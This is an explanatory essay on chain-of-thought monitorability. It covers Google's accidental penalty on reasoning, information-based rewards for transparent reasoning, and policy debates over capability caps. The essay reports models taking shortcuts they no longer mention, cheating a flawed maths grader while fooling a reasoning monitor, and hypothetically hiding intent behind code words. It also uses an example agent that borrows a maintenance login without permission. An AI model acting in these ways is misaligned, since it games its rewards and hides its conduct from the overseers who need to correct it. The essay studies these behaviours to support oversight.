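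A training mistake at Google amounts to a natural experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Together, the two figures suggest that after the penalty the model took fewer shortcuts but left more of them unmentioned. This rough calculation assumes that the percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took and that the number of tasks stayed the same. Of 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have mentioned about 89 and not mentioned about 11. Afterwards it would have mentioned about 35. If those were 63.6% of the new total, the total was about 54, and the model did not mention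 about 20 of them. A developer who looked only at the first figure would miss this increase and think that the penalty had worked quite well.

On that reading, the model took fewer shortcuts overall, but nearly twice as many that a reader of its reasoning would miss. If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks, the result is worse, because these silent shortcuts would have risen by 25 in every 100 tasks. The total would have fallen only if the model had openly taken shortcuts in more than 41 of every 100 tasks to begin with.

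The accident is useful evidence because it happened in a real developer's training run and nobody designed it to produce this result. It's less controlled than a planned experiment, though, because other things change during a training run. How much of the effect can be attributed to the penalty depends on how similar Google's comparison model was. Still, the effect is in the direction researchers would expect. As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* recounts, OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide bad behaviour from that monitor. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

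OpenAI also graded chains of thought by mistake during reinforcement learning, but presented evidence that this had not harmed monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The results may differ because Google penalised the very thing a monitor would look for. A grader that is only occasionally given the reasoning, or that rewards something unrelated to misbehaviour, puts much less pressure on a model to omit incriminating reasoning.

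Anthropic has had a similar accident. Three leading developers have made the same sort of mistake, so a policy of not grading the reasoning is clearly not enough on its own. Developers also need checks that their training software follows the policy.

A model's reasoning might become less informative even if developers never grade it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when training rewards only a model's outputs. Suppose the library agent's developer rewards it only for final messages that look responsible. First, the agent may learn a general habit of sounding responsible, which carries over into its chain of thought. Second, because each token depends on the ones before it, responsible-sounding reasoning makes a responsible-sounding final message more likely. When such a message earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning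 that led to it.

The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem and reports a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in one respect without a loss in another. That's encouraging, because developers can't stop grading outputs. If ordinary grading gradually makes the reasoning less informative, they need a way to grade outputs that keeps the reasoning informative.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

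Developers might also be able to train a model to be easier to monitor. They could reward reasoning that leads a monitor to the right conclusion, but that requires examples with known answers, and the model may learn to satisfy one particular monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output, which requires neither known answers nor a particular monitor.

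The relevant quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if a reader can learn nothing about the output from the reasoning beyond what the prompt already revealed. Anwar and colleagues prove that in this case even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading the reasoning. More generally, if the reasoning carries information *I* about whether the model misbehaved, it can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.02, for example, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

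To turn this into a reward, they have the model attempt the same prompt 16 times, each time with its own reasoning, and compute for each attempt:

information = ln P(output, given its own reasoning) − ln(average P(output, given each of the 16 reasonings))

Suppose the library agent writes down a plan to borrow the maintenance login in 4 of 16 attempts, and then logs in 80% of the time. In the other 12, it writes that it will ask the librarian, and never logs in. The average probability of the login across all 16 attempts is 20%. An attempt in which the agent writes that it will use the login and then does so scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the agent had written only "fixing the remaining rows now" in every attempt, the login would be 20% likely after each, and the score would be ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.

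Anwar and colleagues adjust the score for output length, cap it and add it to the task reward. The score doesn't identify which outputs are bad. The agent gets as much reward for announcing the login as for announcing that it will ask the librarian, if the two are equally informative, so it has no special reason to hide the login.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model, on difficult mathematics problems with scoring that was deliberately flawed to accept any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model for getting past a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write what looked like an honest attempt and then give a negative number. When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that predicts the model's answer, the model cheated less and its reasoning became more transparent. This makes sense because an honest-looking attempt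 doesn't predict a negative answer, so it earns little of the added reward.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues directly tested whether such training can undo damage, using three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had trained against a monitor, and the third had trained on synthetic documents, which researchers use to give a model new beliefs. Further training with the information reward improved monitorability in all three. In undamaged models, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

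These results show that monitorability doesn't have to decline. They are consistent with AISI's statement that the trends show no sign of reversing by themselves, since somebody had to design a reward and run the extra training.

It is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, whereas a frontier agent takes hundreds of actions, and it isn't obvious what should count as its "output". Computing the reward also requires checking how likely each output would be after many different chains of thought, which takes more compute as the outputs get longer.

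A more basic problem is that the formula gives the agent no reward for mentioning an action it would take whatever it wrote beforehand. If the agent would use the maintenance login every time, the login has a probability of 100% after all 16 reasonings, so the score is ln(1/1), or zero. The same applies to a mathematics problem that a model can answer correctly without writing. The reward may therefore be weakest for actions that no longer depend on written reasoning, which are the ones AISI and OpenAI are increasingly worried about. It should work better when the model has not settled on an action before it starts to write.

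A model could also make its reasoning informative in a way that people can't use. If it wrote "teal" before every use of a borrowed login and "amber" before every message to the librarian, the words would predict its behaviour perfectly and earn a full reward. Anwar and colleagues recognise that a monitor may be unable to extract such information, but they think current models have little ability to hide it this way. The reasoning in their experiments stayed almost fully legible, although a stronger model under stronger pressure might behave differently.

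A good next experiment would be to make a larger model better at unwritten reasoning through further pretraining, and then apply the reward. The three damaged models had picked up bad habits, while Astra seems to have gained an ability. Training might be much better at correcting bad habits than at compensating for a new ability.

### What AISI asks of developers

The training experiments support AISI's advice from May not to train on fragile evidence such as written reasoning. Google's case shows what can happen when a company trains on such evidence, even by accident.

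The information reward is an awkward case under that advice because it trains the chain of thought. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the intentions are good or bad, so it gives a model little reason to stop writing down bad ones. A developer could reasonably try it, provided it keeps some other evidence, such as activation probes, out of training to check whether the reasoning has become more honest or only wordier.

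In October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices and that risks were emerging earlier, during development. This matters for monitorability because developers choose a model's architecture, data and rewards long before AISI sees it. A test shortly before release can reveal a problem, but fixing it then may require training the model again.

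AISI wants to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. This follows the British prime minister's commitment at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. For now, AISI's recommendations depend on developers agreeing with them.

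Constantin writes that the European Union's code of practice turns the reporting Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. A filing would be most useful if it covered causes as well as scores. It could include how many times a model loops through its layers, whether any grader saw its reasoning, and how its unwritten reasoning compares with what its perplexity would predict.

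### Whether monitorability is worth some capability

Keeping a model monitorable may make it worse at something else. A developer might have to give up a loop that improves answers, accept a higher perplexity than it could otherwise reach, or pay for extra training. It could also use a smaller model that reasons for longer, since Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, but customers would wait longer for answers. In 2025, OpenAI researchers called this kind of sacrifice the "monitorability tax".

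In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. They start from the 2026 incidents in which agents from several developers broke into outside systems, and they focus on accountability. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what the agents had written. If the agents had planned it all internally, investigators would have known what they did but had far less idea why.

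The main counterargument is that a well-behaved model that is hard to monitor is better than a badly behaved one that is easy to monitor. OpenAI's system card for Astra calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever for avoiding harm, with monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Better alignment does reduce misbehaviour, but undetected misbehaviour can still rise. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but the monitor misses 15% of cases instead of 5%, undetected misbehaviour goes up by half. Much of the evidence for better alignment also comes from monitoring, so the argument gets weaker as monitorability falls.

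Neither side can say how large the sacrifice would be. For example, nobody has published how much worse Astra would be without its loop. If it would be only slightly worse, giving up the loop would be an easy decision. If it would lose a year's progress, a company that gave up the loop alone could lose its customers to one that kept it, and monitoring would be no better overall.

This is why some of the people involved want shared limits. When the reports about Astra appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom". Pachocki also wants to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into widely mandated requirements, and in November proposed using perplexity to help set common limits. Kaplan describes the idea as a commitment by each developer not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour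 has reached a particular milestone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. OpenAI acknowledged that sharing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, particularly once a cap forced companies to put all their effort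 into other kinds of improvement, and treats the result as the most that a cap could slow progress.

A cap on perplexity would require a large sacrifice and might not preserve enough monitorability. It should restrain unwritten reasoning, but the remaining progress would come largely from reinforcement learning and other later training, which can increase a model's control over what it writes. The cap also wouldn't stop a company from adding more loops. A required minimum level of monitorability would cover all three, and each company could look for the least burdensome way to meet it. But the companies would first have to agree on a test, and the test would have to keep working on models that may recognise it.
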